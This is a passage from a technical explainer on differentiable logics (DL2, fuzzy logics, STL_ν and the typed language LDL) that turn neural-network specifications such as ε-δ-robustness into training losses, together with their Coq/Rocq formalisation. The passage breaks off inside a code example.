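# The logic of differentiable logics: a common language for turning specifications into training losses, and its machine-checked proofs

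## Logical specifications as training losses, and what a proof assistant checks

A differentiable logic is a formal language for stating requirements on a neural network, with a rule that turns each statement into a real-valued function. The function's value reflects how close the network is to meeting the requirement, and ordinary training methods can improve that value. Several research groups devised such logics separately between 2019 and 2022. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common language, LDL, in which the existing logics become different interpretations of the same formulas. *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2024) rewrote the core of LDL in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

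### Networks, losses and gradients

A neural network is a function f that takes a list of numbers and returns another. For example, a classifier for handwritten digits can take a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels as a list of 784 numbers, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and return ten numbers, one per digit, which can be read as probabilities. The output depends on the network's weights, which are adjustable numbers inside the function. Even a small network has tens of thousands of them. Training is the search for good weights, and it starts from a dataset of pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y is the desired output.

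A loss function turns the mismatch between f(x) and y into a single number, which is smaller when the match is better. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy. For an image with one correct label, this is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to that label. The loss is about 0.11 if the probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 if it is 0.1. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss rises or falls as each weight alone changes. Training moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with other examples, usually thousands of times. Where the loss is flat, the gradient is zero and the weights don't change.

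### Robustness, and why accurate networks lack it

Ordinary training computes the loss only at the inputs in the dataset, and many requirements concern other inputs as well. The standard example is ε-δ-robustness. Ślusarz and colleagues define a network f to be ε-δ-robust around an input x̂ if

∀x: ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε ⇒ ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ

This means that whenever an input x lies within distance ε of x̂, the output for x lies within distance δ of the output for x̂. The double bars denote a distance, which for images is usually the L∞ distance, the largest change in any single pixel. Suppose x̂ is a scan of a handwritten 7, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Then x ranges over every image made by lightening or darkening the scan's pixels by at most 0.1 each, in any combination, and each of the ten scores must stay within 0.05 of its value for the scan.

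The formula doesn't mention the correct class, so a network that returns the same ten numbers for every image satisfies it, even though that network is useless as a classifier. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, call this definition "standard robustness" and compare it with three others. One of these is "classification robustness", which requires the correct class to keep the highest score but otherwise lets the scores change freely. The work on LDL uses standard robustness as its running example.

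A network can be highly accurate without being robust. In *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, that classified 99.30% of the test images correctly. They then searched near each test image for an image that broke the requirement, with ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.05. Only 0.49% of the images found this way satisfied it. When they chose nearby images at random instead, 85.64% satisfied it. Casadio and colleagues used a stricter test, the verifier Marabou, which tries to prove the requirement for every x in the region. Marabou proved it for 0.5% of the images with an ordinarily trained network for pictures of clothing, and for none with a network for traffic signs. In the same experiments, random sampling had found no violations of standard robustness.

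One reason is that the formula quantifies over inputs outside the dataset, so a network cannot learn the property from data alone, as Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*. The other is that small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a score. Suppose one score were a weighted sum of the 784 pixels, with every weight equal to 0.05 or −0.05. If each pixel changes by 0.1 in a random direction, most of the changes cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.14. If each pixel changes by 0.1 in the direction that matches the sign of its weight, nothing cancels and the score moves by 3.9. A real network is not a weighted sum, but close to a given image it often behaves much like one. Harmful images are therefore easy to find by following the gradient but very hard to find by chance. *Neural Network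 Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* also notes that changes too small to notice can alter an image's classification, and gives the example of a car's vision unit that fails to recognise a pedestrian.

### From a comparison to a penalty

A loss that is 0 when the network satisfies the robustness formula and 1 when it violates it does not work for training, because it is flat almost everywhere. Slight and gross violations both give a loss of 1, and a small change in the weights usually doesn't change that value.

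A differentiable logic supplies a graded number instead. The simplest version comes from DL2, the system that Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, built for training and querying networks. Their translation of "a is at most b" is

max(a − b, 0)

which is the amount by which a exceeds b, or zero if it does not. With a = 5 and b = 3 the penalty is 2, and it falls to 1 if a falls to 4. Once a has reached 3 the comparison holds and the penalty stays at zero. As long as the comparison fails, then, there is a slope to follow. The right-hand side of the robustness formula is also a comparison of this kind, and its penalty is max(‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ − δ, 0). If δ is 0.05 and the output has moved by 0.30, the penalty is 0.25, and training can adjust the weights to shrink it.

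Real specifications join comparisons with "and", "or" and "not", and each connective needs its own operation on numbers. DL2, the fuzzy logics (older systems with truth values from 0 to 1) and STL_ν (a logic with a conjunction designed for gradient methods) all use different operations for "and".

That leaves the words "for every x". Affeldt and colleagues, following Fischer and colleagues, write a requirement in the general form ∀x: P(x) ⇒ S(x), where P is a condition on the input and S a condition that involves the network. They then train towards

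min over θ of ( max over all x satisfying P(x) of L_S(x) )

where θ stands for the weights and L_S for the penalty that the logic assigns to S. One reads this from the inside out. The inner part holds the weights fixed and looks for the worst input, the x with the largest penalty among those that P allows. The outer part then holds that input fixed and adjusts the weights to lower its penalty. Fischer and colleagues describe the arrangement as a game between an adversary, who proposes counterexamples, and an optimizer, who proposes weights.

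The inner search uses projected gradient descent, with gradients taken with respect to the pixels. It repeatedly nudges each pixel in the direction that makes the violation worse, then moves any pixel more than ε from its original value back to that limit. The condition P defines the search region rather than adding a penalty. Fischer and colleagues force x to stay in this region to avoid having to minimise two terms, one for staying near x̂ and another for breaking the requirement. The two terms differ in size, and gradient methods tend to reduce one greedily and make little progress on the other.

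The min-max form is older than DL2. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) presents the training of robust classifiers as an outer minimisation around an inner maximisation, which looks for a version of a data point with high loss. A differentiable logic allows that loss to be replaced with the penalty for some other formula.

On its own the min-max objective would be quite content with the useless network that gives every image the same scores. In practice researchers therefore add the ordinary loss back in. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, minimise the average, over the dataset, of

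L_pred(ŷ, f(x̂)) + λ · max over x near x̂ of ⟦φ⟧(ŷ, f(x))

Here L_pred is a prediction loss such as cross-entropy, φ is the specification, and the double brackets ⟦ ⟧ denote the interpretation function, which turns φ into a number. The factor λ balances the two terms and is chosen so that they affect the weights about equally.

The 2025 MNIST experiment combined the two losses in a similar way. The DL2 penalty raised the share of images found by the inner search that met the requirement from 0.49% to 92.38%, while accuracy fell from 99.30% to 96.96%. But the search is a heuristic, so finding no bad image does not prove that none exists.

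A second, less visible problem is that the penalty may not match the formula. A low penalty is meaningful only if the translation from formula to penalty is faithful. For DL2, Fischer and colleagues showed that the penalty is zero exactly when the formula holds. A logic with other operations needs its own proof of the corresponding statement, which is false for some of the fuzzy logics.

### Types and machine-checked proofs

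The most basic safeguard against a faulty specification is a type system. It gives every expression a type, such as real number, truth value or vector of 784 reals, and determines which types can be combined. A type checker applies these rules before anything runs. For example, it can reject a request for the 800th entry of a 784-entry vector if it has access to the vector's length. Ślusarz and colleagues built LDL so that a vector's type includes its length and the range of positions that can be looked up in it. Such a checker does not establish whether the network is robust, or detect that someone wrote ε = 0.3 but meant 0.03.

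A proof assistant extends the same idea to proofs. Coq's type system is rich enough to express a theorem as a type and a proof as an expression of that type, so checking the proof means checking that the expression has that type. The user writes the definitions, states the theorem and builds the proof step by step with the program's help, and a small core program then checks the result. The user must prove every case and can't skip some by saying they are similar. This matters for differentiable logics because there are half a dozen of them, each with several connectives and a list of properties to establish, and many of the proofs look alike but differ in detail. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, recall that their earlier attempt with pen and paper "drowned in low-level case analysis" and led to errors.

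A proof assistant cannot check whether a definition is the one people had in mind. For example, the 2024 and 2026 papers both define the L∞ distance between x and y as the maximum of x_i − y_i over all positions i, without absolute-value bars. Under this formula, an image in which every pixel is darker by 0.5 is at "distance" −0.5 from the original, and therefore within any ε. Human readers supply the missing bars automatically, but a proof assistant given this formula would check theorems about it as written.

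The wording of a theorem needs the same care. While working on STL_ν, Affeldt and colleagues considered a statement of the form "if a formula has the value +∞, it is true", with a matching clause for −∞ and falsehood. Coq accepts a proof of this statement. But no formula their language could express at that point took an infinite value, so the theorem applied to no cases. They called the proof vacuous and looked for a better statement. Someone who knew only that a machine had checked "soundness" could not have told that the proof was vacuous.

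Coq has long been used outside machine learning. Its package documentation, *coq-coreversion Documentation*, lists among typical applications the certification of the CompCert compiler and a full formal proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem, a major result on finite groups. The developers finished renaming Coq to Rocq with version 9.0, released on 12 March 2025. The 2024 formalisation therefore uses the name Coq and its 2026 extension uses Rocq, but both names refer to the same proof assistant.

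Affeldt and colleagues chose this proof assistant partly for the Mathematical Components libraries, large collections of definitions and proved lemmas that a user can build on. They needed MathComp for algebra, such as the laws of sums, minima and maxima, and MathComp-Analysis for real numbers, limits and derivatives. A differentiable logic requires both because it has to serve as a logic and as a loss. Algebra is used to check whether "A and A" has the same value as "A", and derivatives are used to check whether a small improvement in A improves the value of "A and B", which training depends on.

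In the formal language, the network is just some function from vectors to vectors, so a theorem about DL2's "and" holds for any network in the formula but does not show that any particular network is robust. The names of the properties have also changed. In 2024, "soundness" meant that a formula assigned the value for true is also true in ordinary two-valued logic. By 2026, Affeldt and colleagues were calling that property "adequacy" and using "soundness" for systems of proof rules. For each of these logics, one therefore has to check which properties of its translation have been proved, and under which definitions.

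## Three separate translations, 2019 to 2022: DL2, fuzzy logics and the STL conjunction

The three translations came from groups with different problems, and each group chose the numbers and connectives that suited its own. Fischer and colleagues wanted to train image classifiers on logical constraints and to search for inputs that meet them. Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, wanted to use background knowledge to make up for missing labels. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, were teaching a simulated robot to visit places on time.

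### DL2: adding and multiplying penalties

Fischer and colleagues build constraints from terms. A term is any real-valued expression that could appear in a loss, such as a constant or one of the network's outputs. Two terms joined by =, ≤, ≠ or < form a comparison, and "and", "or" and "not" combine comparisons. L(φ) stands for the penalty of a constraint φ. Besides the penalty max(t − t′, 0) for "t ≤ t′", three rules do most of the work:

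L(t ≠ t′) = ξ if t = t′, and 0 otherwise

L(φ and ψ) = L(φ) + L(ψ)

L(φ or ψ) = L(φ) · L(ψ)

Here ξ is a positive constant, whose exact value has little influence according to *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023). Of the other two comparisons, "t = t′" abbreviates "t ≤ t′ and t′ ≤ t", so its penalty is |t − t′|, and "t < t′" abbreviates "t ≤ t′ and t ≠ t′".

Addition can serve as "and" because penalties are never negative, so a sum is zero only when both parts are. Multiplication can serve as "or" because a product is zero when either factor is. One constraint in the 2019 experiments uses both operations. It applies to CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, and requires the total probability of a group of related classes, such as baby, boy and woman, to be either below ε or above 1 − ε. If ε is 0.05 and the network gives the group a probability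 of 0.3, the two halves have penalties of 0.25 and 0.65, which multiply to give the "or" a penalty of about 0.16. Fischer and colleagues joined 20 such constraints with "and" and trained on them with unlabelled images. The constraint then held in 90.85% of test cases, up from 74.80%, and classification accuracy rose from 45.20% to 47.40%.

"Not" is part of the constraint language, but no operation on penalties corresponds to it, so DL2 rewrites the formula instead. "Not (t ≤ t′)" becomes "t′ < t", "not (φ and ψ)" becomes "not φ or not ψ", and so on until every "not" has been absorbed into a comparison. *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification* (2022) traces the missing operation to the domain, the numbers from zero to infinity. All true formulas have the penalty 0, whether they hold by a wide margin or only just, so an operation for "not" would have to turn 0 into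 something positive and every positive number into 0. Such an operation would be a step function, with no slope on either side for training to follow.

DL2 handles implication the same way, by reading "if φ then ψ" as "not φ or ψ". For example, "if a ≤ 3 then b ≤ 5" becomes "3 < a or b ≤ 5". With a = 1 and b = 7, the penalty is 2 · 2 = 4. With a = 2.99 and b = 7, the implication is just as false, but the penalty is only 0.02 because the first factor is 0.01. At a = 3 exactly, the maximum in the first factor is zero, and only the constant ξ keeps the penalty above zero. So ξ is needed to guarantee that a zero penalty means a true formula, but as a constant it has no gradient for training to follow.

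Two formulas that mean the same can also have different penalties. For example, to require that no entry of a vector exceeds b in size, we can compare only the largest entry with b, or compare every entry with b and join the comparisons with "and". The first penalty has a slope only for the largest entry, while the second can have a slope for every entry that is too large. Fischer and colleagues use the second formula when they search for inputs, and report that it makes the search much faster.

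### Fuzzy logics: degrees of truth

Fuzzy logics go back to the work of Łukasiewicz and Gödel, long before they were used to train neural networks. In these logics, a truth value is a number from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). Van Krieken and colleagues collected many fuzzy operators from the literature and studied how they behave under gradient descent.

In a fuzzy logic, "and" is a t-norm. This is a function T of two truth values that does not depend on their order or grouping, never falls when one of them rises, and satisfies T(1, a) = a. "Not a" is 1 − a. "Or" then follows from the rule that "a or b" means "not (not a and not b)", which gives 1 − T(1 − a, 1 − b). The work on LDL uses four of these logics:

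| Logic | a and b | a or b |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) |
| Yager | max(1 − ((1 − a)^p + (1 − b)^p)^(1/p), 0) | min((a^p + b^p)^(1/p), 1) |
| Product | a · b | a + b − a · b |

Yager logic has a parameter p ≥ 1. It coincides with Łukasiewicz logic at p = 1 and approaches Gödel logic as p grows. These are the definitions in use up to 2024. In 2026, Affeldt and colleagues changed some of the negations and gave each logic a second conjunction.

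Van Krieken and colleagues explain the method with a picture of two objects. The network assigns a confidence of 0.9 to object 1 being a chair, 0.95 to object 2 being part of object 1, 0.5 to object 2 being a cushion and 0.1 to object 2 being an armrest. The picture has no labels, but there is a rule: for all x and y, if x is a chair and y is part of x, then y is a cushion or an armrest. In product logic, the condition has the truth value 0.9 · 0.95 = 0.855, and the conclusion 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.55. Here they compute "if a then c" as 1 − a + a · c, which gives about 0.615. For "for all", they multiply the results for all four ordered pairs of objects. The other three results are close to 1, so the whole rule has the value 0.612.

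The loss is minus this truth value. The confidence for "object 2 is a cushion" has the largest effect of any in the picture, since a small increase in it raises the truth value by about 0.77 times as much. Training therefore pushes the network towards calling the object a cushion, which is probably the correction a person would have suggested.

But an implication can also become truer because its condition becomes falser. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (2020), a conference paper by the same three researchers, compares the slope for lowering the condition, a, with the slope for raising the conclusion, c. For every implication built as "not a or c", including the one above, the two slopes are equal whenever c = 1 − a. If a is 0.9 and c is 0.1, both slopes are 0.9, and training pushes as hard towards "this isn't a chair with a part" as towards "the part is a cushion or an armrest".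 Other fuzzy implications divide the push differently, and van Krieken and colleagues found strong imbalances between the two sides.

The choice of "and" matters at least as much. The Gödel conjunction takes the minimum, so its slope is nonzero only with respect to the smallest value. The Łukasiewicz conjunction of n values is flat unless their average exceeds (n − 1)/n. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that its slope is nonzero for only 1/n! of all possible inputs, which is half of them for two values and less than 1% for five. Fischer and colleagues raised this problem in 2019 against Probabilistic Soft Logic, an earlier system with the same formula. If two numbers should both equal 1 and both start at 0.2, the formula max(0.2 + 0.2 − 1, 0) stays at zero under small changes, so the search can't leave its starting point. DL2's penalty, |0.2 − 1| + |0.2 − 1|, falls as soon as either number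 rises.

The slope of the product with respect to each value is the product of all the others. It is positive as long as none of them is zero, but with ten values of 0.5 it is only about 0.002. For rules that begin with "for all", van Krieken and colleagues therefore take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. They found many traditional operators, including some of the best known, "highly unsuitable" for learning. The largest gains in their experiments came from mixtures of operators that break the usual logical laws.

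### The conjunction of Varnai and Dimarogonas

Signal temporal logic, or STL, is a language for specifying how a system should behave over time, such as "always be within four seconds of your next visit to the charging station". A robustness metric gives each formula a real number, positive if the behaviour meets the requirement and negative if it violates it. A basic statement h(x) ≥ 0 has the value h(x), so "a is at most b", written as b − a ≥ 0, has the value b − a. Unlike DL2's penalty, this value keeps changing after the comparison holds, so it shows by how much it holds. Negating a formula flips the sign of its value.

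The traditional metric uses the minimum for "and", which hides progress on every conjunct except the worst. Varnai and Dimarogonas wanted a conjunction that responds to partial progress, a property they call shadow-lifting, and still has the right sign. For values a_1, …, a_M, let a_min be the smallest, and let

ã_i = (a_i − a_min) / a_min

Their conjunction is then

Σ a_i · e^(−ν·ã_i) / Σ e^(−ν·ã_i)  if a_min > 0

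Σ a_min · e^(ã_i) · e^(ν·ã_i) / Σ e^(ν·ã_i)  if a_min < 0

0  if a_min = 0

where Σ adds up the terms for all M values and ν is a positive constant.

When a_min is positive, all conjuncts are true and the formula is a weighted average. ã_i is the distance of a_i above the minimum, in multiples of the minimum. The smallest value has ã_i = 0 and weight e^0 = 1, and larger values have weights closer to 0. With ν = 1 and the values 1 and 2, ã is 0 for the 1 and 1 for the 2, so the weights are 1 and e^(−1) ≈ 0.37, and the result is (1 + 2 · 0.37) / 1.37 ≈ 1.27. Because ã is a ratio, 10 and 20 have the same weights and give about 12.7. A larger ν makes the weights fall faster. At ν = 3, which Varnai and Dimarogonas used in their simulations, 1 and 2 give 1.05, and as ν goes to infinity the result approaches the minimum, 1. The logic with this conjunction is STL_ν, and the limiting case is STL_∞.

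When a_min is negative, at least one conjunct is false, so the result has to be negative. A weighted average of the a_i could still be positive. With ν = 1, one value of −1 and eight values of 1, for example, it would be about +0.04. The formula therefore replaces each a_i with a_min · e^(ã_i), which is always negative and lies between a_min and a_i. In this example the result becomes −0.55. Dividing by a negative a_min makes ã_i zero or negative, so the weight e^(ν·ã_i) is again 1 for the smallest value and less for the others.

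For −1 and 2, ã is 0 and −3. The 2 enters the average as −e^(−3) ≈ −0.05, with a weight of about 0.05. The result is (−1 − 0.05 · 0.05) / 1.05 ≈ −0.95, so the true conjunct raises the result slightly from −1 but cannot change its sign.

The remaining case, a_min = 0, is continuous with the other two, since both approach 0 as a_min does. Varnai and Dimarogonas count a value of 0 as satisfied, but when a formula has the value 0, so does its negation, so the sign can't distinguish them. When Affeldt and colleagues restated the definition in 2026, they took positive values as true and negative ones as false.

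With this formula, improving one conjunct can lower the value of the whole conjunction. For example, with ν = 1 and one value fixed at −1, the conjunction is −1 when the other value is also −1, rises to about −0.83 when the other value is near −0.12, then falls to −0.95 at 2 and towards −1 beyond that. Varnai and Dimarogonas show that any conjunction with all six properties on their list must behave this way for some values. They consider this useful on balance, because small gains in every conjunct count for more than a very large gain in one.

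"Or" is defined from "and" and "not", as in the fuzzy logics, by negating the values, taking their conjunction and negating the result. For 1 and 2 with ν = 1, this gives about 1.70.

The conjunction takes any number of values at once because it cannot be built up from pairs. In ordinary logic, "A and B and C" can be read as "(A and B) and C" or as "A and (B and C)", but here the grouping changes the result. With ν = 1 and the values 1, 1 and 2, grouping the two 1s first gives about 1.27, grouping the last two values first gives about 1.12, and the formula for three values gives 1.16. Varnai and Dimarogonas argue that shadow-lifting makes this unavoidable if "A and A" is to have the same value as "A". If grouping made no difference, the triples (1, 1, 1.1) and (1, 1.1, 1.1) would both reduce to the pair (1, 1.1) and have the same value. But a conjunction that responds to partial progress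 should give the second triple a higher value, because one more of its conjuncts has improved. The conjunction also has to handle many terms because "always" in STL amounts to "and" over all the moments in an interval.

Varnai and Dimarogonas tested the formula on a simulated robot that had to keep returning to two nearby regions, with 25 runs for each setting. To compare the formula fairly with the minimum, they measured when the robot first satisfied the task, because the two conjunctions' robustness values are on different scales. In the successful runs, the robot satisfied the task 20 to 25% sooner with the formula than with the minimum. Without a hint about the route, however, only 60% of runs with the formula found a feasible solution, compared with 84% with the minimum. The experiment covered only one task and one learning algorithm.

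### Why the three could not be compared

The problem is worse between the three translations. Suppose a network reports two objects in a picture with confidences of 0.8 and 0.6, and the requirement is that both are present. A fuzzy logic takes the two confidences as truth values. DL2 and STL_ν need something to compare them with, for example the requirement that each confidence is at least 1. With p = 2 for Yager logic and ν = 1 for STL_ν, the results are as follows:

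| Logic | Object 1 | Object 2 | Both | "True" is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Yager | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Product | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 1 |
| DL2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| STL_ν | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.34 | any positive number |

Gödel logic and DL2 both give 0.6, but training should raise the Gödel value and lower the DL2 value. Zero means completely false in the fuzzy logics, true in DL2, and the border between true and false in STL_ν. If each confidence only has to be at least 0.5, DL2's result drops to 0 and STL_ν's rises to 0.12, so the requirement holds in both. The fuzzy values stay the same because the original fuzzy logics have no comparisons and so can't express a threshold.

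The languages also differ, so rescaling the numbers would not have been enough. Ślusarz and colleagues identified what each original definition lacked. DL2 has no operation for "not" and no value for a statement that is simply false. The STL paper defines neither a number for "true" nor an implication, while the fuzzy literature offers several implications for the same "and". Affeldt and colleagues note that only STL originally had connectives for any number of conjuncts, while the others join two at a time. Anyone who wanted to run the same specification through all of them had to fill these gaps first, and how they did so could affect the results.

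"For every x" was another obstacle. Van Krieken and colleagues include it in their language, but only for a finite set of objects, which they can go through one by one. For large sets they propose sampling, and note that the truth value then depends on the sample. Fischer and colleagues handle "for every x" outside the constraint language, by searching for the worst input. Varnai and Dimarogonas have "always" and "eventually", which range over moments in time, not inputs.

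Besides a quantifier, the robustness formula needs operations that subtract one image from another, measure the size of the difference, and apply the same network f to two inputs. A DL2 term can contain all of these, but the translation simply copies terms into the loss as mathematics, so the language itself has no vectors or networks and no types to check them with. Van Krieken and colleagues use networks to supply the truth values of statements such as "object 1 is a chair", and leave functions out of their analysis. So none of the three languages could formally state ε-δ-robustness, the property that researchers most often wanted to train for.

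## The common typed language of 2023

LDL can state ε-δ-robustness because its grammar includes vectors, networks and quantifiers ("for every" and "there is"). Ślusarz and colleagues designed it as a typed first-order language. Because it is first-order, its quantifiers range over things such as numbers and vectors, but not over functions. A specification can therefore begin with "for every image" but not with "for every network".

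### Types and expressions

The language has four simple types, and function types built from them:

| Type | What belongs to it | In the robustness formula |
|---|---|---|
| Bool | truth values | "x is within ε of x̂" |
| Real | real numbers | ε and δ |
| Vec n | lists of n real numbers | an image, with n = 784 |
| Index n | positions 0 to n − 1 in such a list | the position of one pixel |
| s → τ | functions from a simple type s to any type τ | the network f |

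A function with several inputs takes them one at a time. For example, ≤ has the type Real → Real → Bool. Given one number, it returns a function that takes the second number and returns a truth value. In the grammar, the input type s is always simple, so no function can take another function as its input.

The smallest expressions are constants, bound variables such as x, and network variables such as f. Writing two expressions side by side applies the first to the second, so f x is the network's output for x. The keyword lam makes a function. For example, lam (x : Real) . x + 1 adds 1 to its input. The keyword let names an expression, so let (d : Real) = 3 in d × d has the value 9.

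The language also has the connectives ∧ (and), ∨ (or), ¬ (not) and ⇒ (implies), the arithmetic operations +, − and ×, and six comparisons. Square brackets build a vector and an exclamation mark looks up an entry, so [1, 2, 5] ! 2 is 5, because indexing starts at 0. The expression ∀ (x : τ) . e means that e holds for every x of type τ, and ∃ (x : τ) . e means that e holds for at least one.

Every logic uses these same expressions, and only the numbers that the interpretation function assigns to them differ. In LDL, ∧ joins two formulas at a time, which suits some logics better than others. In STL_ν, conjoining three values at once is not the same as conjoining them two at a time. In 2024, Affeldt and colleagues therefore replaced ∧ and ∨ with connectives that take a list of formulas.

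### Two contexts and three rules

Whether v ! i makes sense depends on the types of v and i, which the typing rules take from two contexts. The bound-variable context, ∆, gives the type of every bound variable in scope. The network context, Ξ, gives a pair (m, n) for every network variable, where m is the number of inputs and n the number of outputs. Networks need separate treatment because training takes gradients with respect to their weights, but not to other quantities such as ε or the image x̂.

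The notation Ξ, ∆ ⊩ e : τ means "given these two contexts, e has the type τ". Each rule has its conditions above a line and its conclusion below. The rule for networks is

```
       Ξ[f] = (m, n)
---------------------------
 Ξ, ∆ ⊩ f : Vec m → Vec n
```

In words, if Ξ lists f with m inputs and n outputs, then f is a function from vectors of length m to vectors of length n. The rule for applying a function is

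```
 Ξ, ∆ ⊩ e₁ : τ₁ → τ₂     Ξ, ∆ ⊩ e₂ : τ₁
-----------------------------------------
           Ξ, ∆ ⊩ e₁ e₂ : τ₂
```

If e₁ is a function from τ₁ to τ₂ and e₂ has type τ₁, then e₁ applied to e₂ has type τ₂. The input must have exactly the type the function takes, because τ₁ occurs in both conditions and no rule converts one type into another.

The rule for "for every" is

```
 Ξ, ∆[x → τ] ⊩ e : Bool     τ is not a function type
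------------------------------------------------------
            Ξ, ∆ ⊩ ∀ (x : τ) . e : Bool
```

Here ∆[x → τ] is the context ∆ with the added entry that x has type τ. If e is a truth value under that assumption, then "for every x of type τ, e" is a truth value too. The second condition keeps the language first-order.

The published rules contain two slips that most readers will correct without noticing, but that would cause errors in a type checker built from them. The rules for lam and let add the variable to ∆ with type τ instead of τ₁, the type that the user declared. The checker would therefore accept lam (v : Vec 784) . v + 1 as a valid function, because the body could treat v as a single number. The grammar also includes subtraction, but only + and × have a typing rule, so the checker would reject every specification that subtracts.

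### The robustness specification, line by line

Ślusarz and colleagues write the robustness of a network f on 784-pixel images as a single expression. It starts with a helper function:

```
let (bounded : Vec 784 → Vec 784 → Real → Bool) =
```

The helper takes two vectors of length 784 and a real number, and returns a truth value. The next line names these inputs:

```
lam (v : Vec 784) . lam (u : Vec 784) . lam (a : Real) .
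```

Here v and u are the vectors to compare, and a is the largest difference allowed between them. The comparison goes position by position:

```
∀ (i : Index 784) . let (d : Real) = v ! i − u ! i in
```

For every position i from 0 to 783, d is the difference between the two entries at that position. The condition on d is

```
−a ≤ d ∧ d ≤ a
```

The helper therefore returns "true" exactly when the L∞ distance between v and u is at most a. LDL has no operation for absolute values or maxima, so the helper uses the two comparisons in place of an absolute value and the quantifier in place of a maximum. The comparison −a ≤ d detects large negative differences, which the L∞ formula of 2024 and 2026 misses.

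With the helper defined, the specification proper begins:

```
in lam (ε : Real) . lam (δ : Real) . lam (x̂ : Vec 784) .
```

Because ε, δ and x̂ are inputs, the same text serves for any tolerances and for every image in the dataset. The last line is the robustness formula itself:

```
∀ (x : Vec 784) . (bounded x x̂ ε) ⇒ (bounded (f x) (f x̂) δ)
```

No lam or let introduces f. It is a network variable, and its dimensions come from Ξ.

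The ∀ over i covers 784 positions, so it could be written out as a long "and", while the ∀ over x covers infinitely many images. Ślusarz and colleagues call these finite and infinite quantifiers and interpret them differently.

### How Index n prevents bad lookups

A constant i has the type Index n only if it is one of 0, 1, …, n − 1. The lookup operation has the type Vec n → Index n → Real, with the same n in both places. Suppose someone wants the last pixel of v, which is v ! 783, but forgets that positions count from 0 and writes v ! 784. By the application rule, 784 must have the type Index 784, but only the numbers 0 to 783 have that type. The expression therefore has no type, and a type checker can report the mistake before anyone has trained a network or loaded an image.

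In the helper, i is a variable, so its value isn't known when the checker runs. The declaration i : Index 784 still guarantees that all 784 lookups are in range.

This safety limits what a specification can express. Addition and comparison work only on real numbers, so for positions i and j, neither i + 1 nor i ≠ j has a type. A specification can't refer to "the pixel to the right of pixel i" in general, so anyone who needs it must write out every case with constants.

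### The type error in the example

The types also expose a mistake in the robustness specification. The example doesn't say how many outputs f has. But when Ślusarz and colleagues go on to explain how to interpret the expression, they take f to be a function from ℝ⁷⁸⁴ to ℝ¹⁰, with ten outputs as for a digit classifier. The type check then fails:

1. Ξ[f] is (784, 10), so by the network rule f has the type Vec 784 → Vec 10.
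2. The image x has the type Vec 784, so by the application rule f x has the type Vec 10.
3. The first input of bounded must have the type Vec 784.
4. The application rule therefore gives no type to bounded (f x), and no other rule applies.

The mismatch is in both the preprint and the version that Ślusarz and colleagues published in the conference proceedings in June 2023. It carries over into their worked example of a DL2 loss, where the helper becomes a sum over positions 0 to 783 for both inputs and outputs. Applied to ten scores, that sum would include lookups of 774 entries that don't exist, which Index n is meant to prevent.

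The paper calls an expression well-typed if some pair of contexts gives it a type. By this definition the expression is well-typed, because it can be given a type when Ξ[f] = (784, 784). A network of that shape returns an image as large as its input, as a program that removes noise from scans might. With the ten-output classifier, however, the expression has no type, whatever ∆ contains.

The repair is to have one helper for each length:

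```
let (nearIn : Vec 784 → Vec 784 → Real → Bool) =
    lam (p : Vec 784) . lam (q : Vec 784) . lam (a : Real) .
      ∀ (i : Index 784) . p ! i ≤ q ! i + a  ∧  q ! i ≤ p ! i + a
in
let (nearOut : Vec 10 → Vec 10 → Real → Bool) =
    lam (p : Vec 10) . lam (q : Vec 10) . lam (a : Real) .
      ∀ (i : Index 10) . p ! i ≤ q ! i + a  ∧  q ! i ≤ p ! i + a
in
    lam (x̂ : Vec 784) . lam (ε : Real) . lam (δ : Real) .
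      ∀ (x : Vec 784) . (nearIn x x̂ ε) ⇒ (nearOut (f x) (f x̂) δ)
```

Now f x has type Vec 10, the type nearOut takes, and the whole expression has type Vec 784 → Real → Real → Bool. This version also moves the subtracted terms to the other side of each comparison, so it needs only addition, which has a typing rule. In DL2 and STL_ν, the move doesn't change the value of a comparison, because that value depends only on the difference between the two sides. The move can change the value in the fuzzy logics of the published paper, where it also depends on how large the two sides are.

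Later versions of the property avoid the problem. In 2026, for example, Affeldt and colleagues stated it for a network from ℝᵐ to ℝⁿ, with separate lengths for input and output.

### What LDL can and cannot express

None of the three earlier translations could quantify over infinitely many inputs inside a formula. The framework *Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine et al., 2022) came closer by letting a variable stand for a finite sequence of real numbers, such as the data points in a dataset. Ślusarz and colleagues object that a loss should concern the unknown distribution behind the data, of which the dataset is only a sample.

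In LDL a quantifier can stand anywhere that a truth value can, including inside another quantifier. Classification robustness, which requires the correct class to keep the highest score, is an example. If c is the position of the correct class, with the type Index 10, the last line of the specification becomes

```
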